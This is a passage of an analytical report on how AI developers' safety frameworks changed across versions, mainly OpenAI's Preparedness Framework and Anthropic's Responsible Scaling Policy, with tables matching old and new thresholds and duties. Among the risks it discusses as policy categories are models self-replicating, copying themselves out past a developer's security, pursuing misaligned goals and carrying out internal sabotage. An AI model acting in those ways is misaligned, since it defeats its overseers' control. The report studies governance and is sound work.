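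Version 2 also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other company. The Beta's rule has no such exception, and Zhu codes the new clause as a weakening.

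The harm that OpenAI has to prevent is narrower too. The Beta covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals". Version 2 replaces "many individuals" with thousands of people. A risk, remaining after safeguards, of an attack that killed several hundred people would fall below Version 2's definition of severe harm, although several hundred is surely "many".

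The substitution test shows fairly clearly that version 2 changed the rule, because the old and new wordings can block different models. Suppose version 2 required safeguards that bring a High model down to Medium, instead of safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI might then have to hold back a model that rarely refuses but has excellent monitoring, because it would still score High in a test. It might also be able to deploy a model that refuses every test question but gives way to a new form of attack. OpenAI kept the requirement to make a dangerous model safe enough before deployment, but replaced a defined pass mark with a judgement. That makes the rule harder to check, even if OpenAI applies it more strictly. The exception for competitors is easier to classify, because it permits weaker safeguards in a situation where the Beta did not.

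The wording about development at Critical became firmer. The Beta let OpenAI continue developing a model once mitigations had brought it down to High, and exempted work that made the model safer. Version 2 requires a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, with no exemption for safety work. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before the update.

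### High and Critical beside the tiers of 2026

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework uses numbered tiers, and in cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match High and Critical.

| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework | Difference in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tier 1: help no better than public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | The whole tier |
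| High: removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Tier 2 | Adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" |
| Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new attacks from a general goal | Tier 3 | Almost none |

The words added to Tier 2 could narrow it. A model that removed bottlenecks for a large state programme, but was too complex or expensive for a small group to use, would be High and arguably not Tier 2. OpenAI may instead have meant the added words only to explain why removing bottlenecks is dangerous, in which case the two definitions cover the same models.

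OpenAI dropped the Beta's two lower levels, Low and Medium, from version 2 without replacing them. In 2026 it introduced Tier 1, which covers much the same ground. An analyst who compared only the 2023 and 2026 texts might think that OpenAI had merged the two levels.

The wording also matches closely for biological threats, but the tiers for loss of control don't repeat version 2's thresholds for AI self-improvement. Tier 2 therefore corresponds to High in only some categories.

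Even where their other definitions match, the documents define severe harm differently. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework defines it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, Version 2's threshold is 40 times higher for people harmed, and it is at least 200 times higher for financial damage. In the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

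This can affect whether OpenAI may deploy a model. Suppose a model is both High and Tier 2, and its safeguards would stop any attack that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage but might not stop one that caused $2 billion. The remaining risk is too small to count as severe harm under version 2, but it does count under the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI then cannot deploy the model if the risk exceeds what the company considers acceptable.

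The consequences of reaching the top tier also differ. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework does not specifically require a halt at Tier 3, and OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. An analyst who assumed Tier 3 was Critical renamed could wrongly record that the halt had been removed. When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it was still applying the Critical label to Astra months later. Both sets of tiers are in force, so a correspondence table should list them as parallel tiers.

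### What is left of the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels began as a single scale for both models and protections, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels. In version 1.0, each level is a table row that lists dangerous capabilities, the measures Anthropic needs to store a model with them, and the measures it needs to deploy one. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-3" mainly meant the measures, but could also describe a model that needed them.

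A model became ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Because the ASL-3 row combined capabilities, security measures and deployment measures, either capability required all of the measures.

In version 2.0, Anthropic split each row into a Capability Threshold, which described what a model could do, and Required Safeguards, which described the protections a model with that capability needed. Anthropic (2024) applied ASL-2 standards to its models at the time and ASL-3 standards to more dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or autonomous research.

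Along with the split, Anthropic changed which capabilities require ASL-3 safeguards, so an analyst who replaces "ASL-3 model" with "a model whose capabilities require ASL-3 safeguards" would change some of the duties. Anthropic turned the threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, which prompts further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards. Under the old definition, a model that reached that threshold would have needed the full ASL-3 measures.

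Separating capabilities from safeguards also undermined an older promise. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to defining the ASL-4 evaluations before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to doing the same at each later level. In version 2.1, it replaced this with a promise to reconsider the whole list of Capability Thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It explained that the thresholds don't naturally fall into levels.

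| Version | What "ASL-3" refers to | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | A kind of model, and the measures it needs | A step on a scale of danger |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | A set of safeguards | What a model needs after crossing certain thresholds |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | Protections that Anthropic already has | A minimum for chemical and biological risks |

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only for its present protections. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for more capable future models, so it now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. ASL-3 remains a minimum because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections". It also extends these protections to a wider set of uses related to novel chemical and biological weapons.

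The substitution test is hard to apply to that promise because the policy no longer defines ASL-3 in full. Version 2.2 defined the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. Version 3.0 names some of the measures, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and rewards for people who report weaknesses, but refers to the rest of the security measures only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". It links to an announcement for details and allows the specifics to change as long as the protections remain equally robust. "ASL-3" could therefore mean the standard in version 2.2 or the measures Anthropic had in place when it wrote version 3.0. An analyst has to choose one, record the choice and save a copy of the linked page.

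### Renamed documents

Developers also rename entire frameworks. Zhu's list of documents shows that Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in December 2025. Someone searching for "Frontier AI Framework" might find Meta's old policy and xAI's new one, and wrongly conclude that Meta had not revised its policy since 2025. Zhu counted 81 material changes in Meta's revision, including 57 new commitments.

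Two developers can also use the same title. Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, more than a year before OpenAI used the name for its own document. The similar term "frontier AI framework" is the general name in California's law for the document that large developers must publish.

Zhu built each developer's list of versions from its framework pages and version histories, then checked announcements and copies in the Internet Archive. Zhu used other organisations' trackers only as leads. Meta labelled its retitled framework version 2. A reader going through the company's own pages would notice that label, but someone searching for the old title could miss it.

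## Split and merged categories, thresholds and duties

When a developer renames a tier, each old provision still matches one new provision. A developer can also split one provision into several or merge several into one. This doesn't have to change what the developer does. For example, a company can promise to test its models for chemical and biological weapons in one sentence or in two. But developers often change the contents of provisions while rearranging them, and the new headings make those changes hard to see.

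### The coverage test

In the coverage test, the analyst first lists everything the old provision or provisions covered, such as each kind of weapon, each model ability or each body that had to approve a decision, and notes the duty attached to each item. The analyst then looks for each item in the new text and compares its new duty with the old one. Repeating the test from new to old finds anything the developer added.

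Suppose a company has to add safeguards to any model that can write malware, and a separate threshold requires the same safeguards for any model that can find unknown software flaws. If the company merges the two thresholds, joining them with "and" rather than "or" can determine whether a model with only one of these abilities still needs the safeguards.

| What the model can do | Two old thresholds | Merged with "or" | Merged with "and" |
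|---|---|---|---|
| Write malware only | Safeguards | Safeguards | None |
| Find flaws only | Safeguards | Safeguards | None |
| Both | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The old thresholds covered any model that could either write malware or find flaws. If a new version merges them with "and", the merged threshold covers only models that can do both. The merged threshold still contains nearly all the old wording, so a text-matching program would probably treat it as a close match.

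### OpenAI's weapons category

In the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one category, CBRN. A model could reach High by giving people with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating any of these threats. OpenAI then had to limit the model's deployment and protect it more strongly against theft.

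Version 2 splits the category into a tracked category for biological and chemical capabilities and a research category for nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Research categories are areas that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet those criteria. OpenAI says it is developing threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen) and better tests for these areas.

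| Part of the old category | Place in version 2 | High and Critical thresholds | Safeguards required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked category | Yes | Yes, at High |
| Nuclear and radiological | Research category | No | None specific to this risk |

Suppose a model can guide a physics undergraduate through building a radiological weapon but can't help with biological or chemical weapons. Under the Beta, it would be rated High, and OpenAI would have to hold it back until safeguards reduced the risk. Under version 2, that ability alone doesn't place the model in any tier, so the thresholds no longer require OpenAI to hold it back, though it might still decide to.

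There are reasonable arguments for the change. Even in the Beta, OpenAI was especially concerned about biological and chemical threats because their materials are easier to obtain. Mowshowitz, who objects to much of version 2, accepts this part of it. He describes nuclear and radiological threats as "demoted" but considers biology by far the biggest of the four dangers. A correspondence table should still record that the nuclear and radiological part lost its threshold, even if nobody objects.

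Anthropic narrowed its weapons thresholds too. In version 2.2 they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the two weapons rows in version 3.0 cover only chemical and biological ones. A model that could automate the work of a top-tier weapons laboratory might reach version 3.0's threshold for automated research, but that requires far more capability than helping an undergraduate. OpenAI gave the part it stopped tracking a named place in its new framework, whereas Anthropic's table of thresholds in version 3.0 has no row for radiological or nuclear weapons.

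OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework again lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as a single category. The split remains in the Preparedness Framework, which is still in force, so the correspondence table needs an entry for each document. An analyst who compared only the category names in 2023 and 2026 would find CBRN in both and might miss the split.

### OpenAI's autonomy category

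The Beta's model autonomy category is harder to trace because it covered several abilities. Its Critical threshold listed alternatives joined by "or", so meeting any one of them made a model Critical. In version 2, OpenAI split the category into a tracked category (AI self-improvement) and research categories. The table gives the closest match for each ability.

| Ability in the Beta | Level in the Beta | Closest category in version 2 | Tracked in version 2 |
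|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a varied set of chained actions and acquires resources | Medium | Long-range autonomy | No |
| Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | High | AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Conducts AI research with full autonomy | Critical | AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Survives and replicates "in the wild" with minimal instruction | Critical | Autonomous replication and adaptation | No |
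| Copies itself out past the company's current security | Critical | Autonomous replication and adaptation, or undermining safeguards | No |

Matching by name would mislead an analyst here, whichever pair they chose. Pairing "model autonomy" with "long-range autonomy" would suggest that the whole category had lost its thresholds, and pairing it with AI self-improvement would suggest that the whole category had kept them.

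Some untracked rows also lost more restrictions than others. The Beta did not limit deployment of a Medium model, so moving its abilities to a research category removed a score but no restriction. For the two abilities at Critical, the Beta limited both further development and deployment, and OpenAI needed dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. In version 2, a model that could not do AI research would not reach a threshold through its ability to survive and copy itself.

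A model that can escape from its developer and support itself financially is probably very good at programming and hacking, so it might well reach the thresholds for self-improvement or cybersecurity. The analyst can note this possible overlap but should not record it as a surviving duty, because it depends on how models develop and OpenAI did not promise that the other thresholds would cover such models. In the Beta, OpenAI applied its rules to each category separately because capabilities in different areas "do not necessarily occur at the same rate".

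### Anthropic's AI research threshold, before and after its split

Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research and later merged the two halves, so its history shows what the coverage test can find in a split and in a merge.

Anthropic introduced the threshold in version 2.0. A model reached it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or causing a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling. Effective scaling is the growth of training effort, counting better methods as well as more computing power.

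Anthropic defined this acceleration as two years of progress in one, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. It estimated that computing power for training had grown 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms had contributed a further 2.8-fold and improvements after training another 3-fold. The product of these is about 35-fold growth a year. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

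Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold. It also expected to need stronger security, especially if the acceleration occurred, and a strong "affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend). An affirmative case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has dealt with a danger. Requiring one prevents the developer from proceeding merely because nobody has proved the danger is real.

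In version 2.1, Anthropic gave each ability its own threshold, calling the lower one AI R&D-4 and the higher one AI R&D-5.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1, AI R&D-4 | Version 2.1, AI R&D-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Automates an entry-level researcher, or dramatically accelerates scaling | Automates an entry-level researcher | Dramatically accelerates scaling |
| Security required | At least ASL-3 | ASL-3 | At least ASL-4 |
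| Stronger security | Expected | Not mentioned | Possibly required |
| Affirmative case | Expected | Promised | Expected |

The old threshold already joined its abilities with "or", so the split left none of them uncovered. It mostly made the duties firmer. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic now promised an affirmative case that would identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. For AI R&D-5, the minimum security standard rose from ASL-3 to ASL-4, which was meant to stop theft by states. The only loosening was at AI R&D-4, where Anthropic no longer expected to need more than ASL-3 security.

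On its policy page, Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 "minor updates". That description is fair for the thresholds but understates the change to the duties, because version 2.1 turned an expectation into a promise.

Version 2.2 repeats both thresholds word for word, but its changelog entry is useful for matching. In the entry, Anthropic says that the dangers behind AI R&D-4 generally involve AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and don't depend on theft of the model.

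### The merger in version 3.0

In version 3.0, Anthropic replaced the pair with one threshold, "Automated R&D in key domains". A model reaches it, and counts as "highly capable", if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, and the measure is again two years of progress in one year.

The coverage test finds a counterpart for AI R&D-5 but none for the ability in AI R&D-4, even though the single new threshold looks like a merger of the two and the words "automate" and "accelerate" recall both. A model that can replace one entry-level researcher is nowhere near replacing a large, top-tier team. Anthropic seems aware of the gap, because in the same row it writes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding versions of the same measures, which is roughly what AI R&D-4 was.

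The affirmative case for AI R&D-4 has a possible counterpart in the row on "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are autonomous enough for harmful sabotage to be plausible. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will describe such systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring practices, and the overall level of risk.

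There is good evidence that this row succeeds the affirmative case, although Anthropic doesn't call it the successor. The changelog for version 2.2 connects AI R&D-4 with internal sabotage. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic published a Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6. It had concluded that the model did not reach AI R&D-4, but wrote that this was becoming hard to establish without subjective judgements. Rather than rely on those judgements alone, it had promised such reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

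That timing can be read in two ways. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold just as it was becoming difficult to show that its models were below it, which is when a threshold matters most. But the company had begun to report on sabotage before it was required to, and the reporting continued after the threshold was gone. A table that tracks the threshold and the duty separately can record both facts.

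The match is weakest in what the two provisions require. An affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risk to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report has to assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, so a large risk can pass if the benefits are large enough. Making a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage is now a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

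The table records the change from version 2.2 to version 3.0, with a row for each part.

| Part of version 2.2 | Counterpart in version 3.0 | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 threshold | None | The new research threshold begins at large, top-tier teams | Removed |
| AI R&D-4: ASL-3 security | None for research | Anthropic now promises ASL-3 protections only for weapons risks | Removed, though the weapons rows may protect the same models |
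| AI R&D-4: identify risks from misaligned models | Sabotage row: report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | The trigger is now access and autonomy, not skill at research | Kept, with a new trigger |
| AI R&D-4: explain how the risks became acceptable | Sabotage row: report the overall level of risk | Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable | Weakened |
| AI R&D-5 threshold | Automated R&D threshold | Still two years of progress in one, but without the 1,000-fold figure | Mostly kept |
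| AI R&D-5: at least ASL-4 security | Automated R&D row: ambitious security research projects | Protection against states is now only recommended | Weakened |
| AI R&D-5: affirmative case expected | Automated R&D row: alignment assessments and externally reviewed Risk Reports | "Expect" has become "will", but the reports need not show acceptable risk | Firmer but narrower |

The word "will" in the last two rows needs some caution. Anthropic notes that this column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, and many of the measures come from its non-binding Roadmap. Williams and Freund accordingly describe the duty at this threshold as a commitment to pursue the Roadmap's relevant goals, which is weaker than a commitment to reach them.

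### What a match with AI R&D-5 alone would miss

The new research threshold and AI R&D-5 use the same measure, two years' progress in one year. But pairing the new threshold only with AI R&D-5 would reduce the table to its last three rows and misleadingly suggest that Anthropic had kept its research threshold and changed the duties around it.

The shorter table would have left out the other four rows. Suppose a model can do everything an entry-level researcher does but barely speeds up AI progress as a whole. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to protect it with ASL-3 security and make an affirmative case about misaligned goals. Under version 3.0, the model doesn't reach the research threshold. Without those rows, a reader would not learn that Anthropic had dropped its earlier warning point.

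Marking AI R&D-4 as "removed" in a single row would be the opposite mistake, because it would imply that Anthropic no longer had to report on the dangers of misaligned models until they could transform AI research. But the sabotage row may apply sooner than AI R&D-4 did, since it requires only a "moderate" capacity to act autonomously. A model could have that capacity, and wide access to a company's systems, without being able to replace a researcher.

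### The rewordings after the merger

In version 3.1, Anthropic kept the planned measures for automated research but replaced the working test with two alternatives. A model reaches the threshold if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

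This restores the "automate or accelerate" structure of version 2.0 but does not bring back AI R&D-4, because the new wording concerns the whole research staff rather than one entry-level researcher. An analyst who compared those two versions directly might wrongly think that AI R&D-4 had returned.

Anthropic also changed what counts as a dramatic acceleration. Progress had to be twice as fast as it would be without significant contributions from AI, rather than twice the 2018–2024 average. Because growth compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly multiple. In Anthropic's example, a baseline of 9-fold growth a year becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold. The new definition also required it to be plausible that automated research was substantially responsible and that the trend could lead to still greater acceleration.

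The new baseline could make the test much easier to meet. Suppose progress ran at 36-fold a year from 2018 to 2024 and still does, but would have slowed to 6-fold a year without AI tools. A 36-fold gain is two successive 6-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, even though progress is no faster than before.

Anthropic ruled out this case in version 3.4 by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended rate the company observed before AI made significant contributions, measured over at least three generations of models. The table applies each version's test of acceleration to the example, with 36-fold as that fastest rate.

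| Version | Yearly growth needed | Does 36-fold growth meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 36 × 36 = 1,296-fold | No |
| 3.1 | 6 × 6 = 36-fold | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| 3.4 | 36 × 36 = 1,296-fold | No |

Version 3.4 also requires that continued progress seem "likely" to bring greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems, but admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

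That is an understandable reason to revise a definition twice in five months, but a table that compared only versions 3.0 and 3.4 would omit the easier test that applied from April to July. Recording version 3.4 as a return to version 3.0 would also be wrong, because Anthropic kept the alternative about replacing its research staff, which a model could meet before anyone observed faster progress.

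The clause on delaying development and Anthropic's duty to seek outside review both depend on this definition. If a Risk Report covers a model that meets the definition and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version, the company must have at least one outside reviewer examine the report.

### Three councils and one "function"

Developers can merge the bodies that carry out a duty as well as the dangers it covers. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils in its provisions on internal review, but the later text refers instead to an "appropriate governance function".

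The later provision is clearly the counterpart, since both set out who inside the company reviews its safety decisions. To compare coverage, the analyst needs to know whether the old text required all three councils to approve a decision or only one. If it required all three, replacing them with one function could have removed two approvals. Otherwise, the number of approvals may be the same as before.

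Either way, the duty has become harder to check. An outsider could ask whether a named council had met and what it had decided, but it is much less clear how anyone could show that the company had used an inappropriate function. The new phrase could refer to the same three councils, one of them or a single manager.

Google DeepMind may have had a harmless reason for the change. Companies often reorganise their committees, so a framework that names a council can be out of date within months. A general description can also cover a new body that is better qualified than the old ones. But the company could have listed the current bodies in an appendix and updated it as they changed. Without such a list, it is sensible to record that the duty to review survives but the actor is less specific. Recording three removals would be too harsh, since the bodies may all still be doing the work.

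### One row or several for a partly surviving provision

When the coverage test shows that only part of a provision survives, the analyst has to decide how to record it. OpenAI's weapons category, for example, could have one row with a mixed result or a row for each part.

| Method | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One row | CBRN category | Partly kept: biological and chemical threats remain tracked; nuclear and radiological threats do not |
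| One row per part | Biological and chemical threats | Still tracked, with revised thresholds |
| | Nuclear and radiological threats | Thresholds removed; research continues |

A single row follows the developer's own divisions, so readers can find the provision in the old text and two analysts are more likely to produce the same list. It also keeps the analyst from giving minor parts too much prominence. The lower half of the table gives nuclear and radiological threats as much space as biological and chemical ones, which OpenAI and Mowshowitz both consider more pressing. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Dividing one category by four kinds of weapon and three duties (security, deployment and development) would produce twelve rows.

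Separate rows are useful because a mixed result is easy to misread. If the analyst shortened the single entry to "weakened", a reader might think the rules had loosened slightly for all four weapons, when two of them had lost their thresholds altogether. Separate rows also let someone who doubts that the sabotage row replaced Anthropic's affirmative case reject that match without reopening the ones for AI R&D-5.

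Separate rows are better when the parts have different outcomes, provided that the divisions follow the old text. Alternatives in a trigger can have their own rows, because each one is enough to trigger the duty. Replicating in the wild and conducting AI research were alternatives of this kind in OpenAI's Beta. Duties joined by "and" can also have separate rows, because a developer can keep one and drop the other. But conditions joined by "and" in a trigger should stay in one row. A rule for models that can both plan and carry out an attack doesn't cover a model that can only plan one, so splitting the conditions would create two thresholds the developer never set.

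The analyst can then combine any parts with the same outcome, which reduces the twelve possible rows for OpenAI's weapons category to two. Numbering the rows 7a and 7b, for example, shows that they came from one provision. Readers can also count either provisions or parts, though the analyst has to state which one any total uses.

A summary of the whole provision can go above these rows, but it shouldn't treat gains and losses as cancelling out. When Anthropic split its research threshold in version 2.1, it promised an affirmative case for models that could automate an entry-level researcher, and stopped expecting them to need stronger security than ASL-3. Calling that "unchanged overall" would be wrong about both duties. An accurate summary would be "firmer on the affirmative case, weaker on expected security".

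## Provisions moved into recommendations or other documents

Developers sometimes take a provision out of their commitments and put it, or something close to it, in a list of recommendations or another document. An analyst who searches only the commitments will report the provision as removed, while one who searches everything the developer has published may report it as preserved even if it no longer binds the developer.

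### Moves and relocations

A provision that has only moved is still a commitment. In section 7.1 of version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Section 4 of version 3.0 repeats the promise word for word, in a list that Anthropic still introduces with "We commit to".

A relocation takes the provision out of the commitments. What else is likely to change depends on where the provision goes.

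| Destination | What tends to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A recommendations section in the same framework | Who has to act, and how firmly | Anthropic's future protection against theft by states |
| A companion document about the same risks | The level of detail, and what it takes to drop the provision | Anthropic's security audits |
| A document with another purpose | The duty itself | OpenAI's limits on persuasive models |

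A provision that remains in the framework has not moved, even if another document also covers it. Anthropic has a separate policy on how staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy still contains the promise to maintain a reporting process. The counterpart is therefore in the framework, and the separate policy supplements it.

Moving a provision to another document can make it easier to drop, even if the wording stays the same. Under version 3.0, Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the policy, and the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company sets no such condition for changing its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the Roadmap as "subject to change" and promises only to strive not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them.

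### Security Level 4 becomes a recommendation

RAND grades protection for model weights on a five-level scale. A developer at Level 4 should be able to stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, and one at Level 5 should be able to stop most of their top-priority operations.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is less demanding. In version 2.2, Anthropic did not require it to protect against state programmes that specifically target the company, or against about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for AI R&D-5, its upper threshold for AI research. It also expected to need ASL-4 security for CBRN-4, the threshold for models that substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons.

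In version 3.0, Level 4 appears only in the column of recommendations for the whole industry.

| Danger | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0, Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0, recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced or novel weapons | ASL-4 security expected | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider set of uses | Security roughly at Level 4 |
| Dramatically faster AI research | At least ASL-4 security required | Ambitious "moonshot" research into security | Security roughly at Level 4 |

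Williams and Freund treat Level 4 as the old ASL-4 security standard under another name. The match is reasonable because both concern theft by states, but it is only approximate. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 and warned that AI R&D-5 might need a stronger standard, which could have meant Level 5.

The recommendation is more specific than the old requirement because it refers to a published scale. But Anthropic writes only that adequate protection "would likely mean" security roughly at that level. Anthropic would base the exact requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

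Anthropic is a frontier developer, so the recommendations apply to it too. It says it expects to keep meeting those on known chemical and biological weapons and on sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee this. It states no such expectation in the two rows that mention Level 4. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which it could do while remaining well below Level 4.

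Anthropic still makes some promises that don't depend on other companies, though none of them requires it to reach Level 4. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, extend them to more uses related to novel weapons, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy proposals with governments. At the research threshold, it also promises to fund and complete significant security research projects.

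Two other provisions tie the recommendation to Anthropic's own conduct. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must discuss, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting the recommended standards, so readers may learn how far short it falls. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it must have a strong safety argument "along the lines of" its recommendations, or delay. Something close to Level 4 could then become a condition for going ahead again.

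A correspondence table therefore needs to record more than "weakened" for this duty. Anthropic replaced a required level of protection with a promise of research, and moved that level to the recommendations. It still recommends protection against states, but doesn't promise to provide it. A reader who saw only the promise of research might think Anthropic no longer considered that protection necessary.

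As of version 3.4, the recommendation had not returned to Anthropic's commitments, and Level 4 still appeared only in the industry column. This difference may already matter, because Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it had reached its automated-research threshold. If the same evidence would also have met the test for AI R&D-5, version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, unless Anthropic had used its exception for competitors.

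### What the escape clause changes

That exception, often called the escape clause, is the footnote that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards, including ASL-4 security, if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. On this view, the move changed little, because Anthropic had never promised to protect its models against states regardless of what its competitors did.

Williams and Freund say the clause is partly why they are less concerned than others about the loss of the pause commitment. They add that Anthropic hasn't lowered any existing protection, and that the update seems to weaken only its promises about future ones. They think keeping the old promise and then using the exception would have been worse than openly changing the policy, because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

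But the exception required Anthropic to reach a conclusion about a competitor before lowering its safeguards, and ASL-4 was required until it did. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can stay below Level 4 without reaching any conclusion about a competitor.

The escape clause also came with duties of its own, and these have counterparts in version 3.0's rules for Risk Reports.

| If Anthropic relies on competitors' risks | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
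|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging the risk | Acknowledge the overall level of risk | Acknowledge significant risks from its own models, even if they add little to the total |
| Regulation | Invest significantly in making the case to the US government | Describe the steps it took to encourage regulation |
| Approval | No special approval in the footnote | Explicit approval by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument plays a major role |

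Anthropic's duty to campaign has become a duty to report on its campaigning, which it could satisfy by describing very modest efforts. However, a new, stricter approval rule requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision to proceed.

The fairest entry is that Anthropic moved a security requirement with a narrow exception into a list of recommendations, and kept it as a possible condition only in certain competitive situations. The escape clause meant the old requirement was not an absolute promise, but it was still a requirement.

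### Security audits in a compliance document

One of version 2.2's criteria for ASL-3 security required Anthropic to develop plans to audit its security programme and share the findings with management. Zhu first coded this commitment as "removed" in version 3.0, but changed the code to "relocated" after all three repeat runs of the coding model found a match in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework.

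The matching passage is much more general. It describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and mentions penetration tests, vulnerability reporting programmes, third-party risk assessments and incident drills.

| Element | Version 2.2 | Frontier Compliance Framework, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic, with independent experts for some of the work | Not named, though some of the review is independent |
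| Trigger | A model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard | None; the passage describes a continuing practice |
| Duty | Plan audits; share findings and progress on fixes with management | Test and review regularly; use the results to improve security |
| Object | The design and implementation of the security programme | Security controls |
| Force | A criterion Anthropic "will need to satisfy", though the detailed contents are only what it expects | Present tense for testing and review; "aim to" for keeping defences robust |

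Some of the old provision clearly survives, since both texts concern how Anthropic checks that its security works and both involve independent people. The new wording is firmer in one respect. Taken literally, version 2.2 required plans to audit, whereas the compliance document describes testing and review as something the company does. Zhu's coding rules treat a present-tense description of a practice as equal in force to "will".

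Most of what was lost is detail. Anthropic had expected independent experts to check its assessment of threats and auditors to test a sample of its controls. It had also expected regular attacks by red-teamers with an industry-wide reputation and a record in competitions. The compliance passage mentions penetration testing but not who should do it. It also mentions "third party risk assessments", but in corporate security that phrase usually means assessing the risks that suppliers create, so it probably doesn't replace the outside check on threats. The passage doesn't mention reporting to management.

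Under the old criterion, Anthropic also promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it couldn't show that it met the ASL-3 criteria. The passage in the compliance document includes no such consequence for a missed or failed review.

However, a promise may be easier to enforce in the compliance document than in the Responsible Scaling Policy, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it. Anthropic described the document, published in December 2025, as its framework for complying with the law, and said the policy would remain voluntary. It also argued that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. But legal backing adds little if the text is vague. "Regularly" could mean every month or every three years, and a company could satisfy a promise of independent review with one that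 looked at very little.

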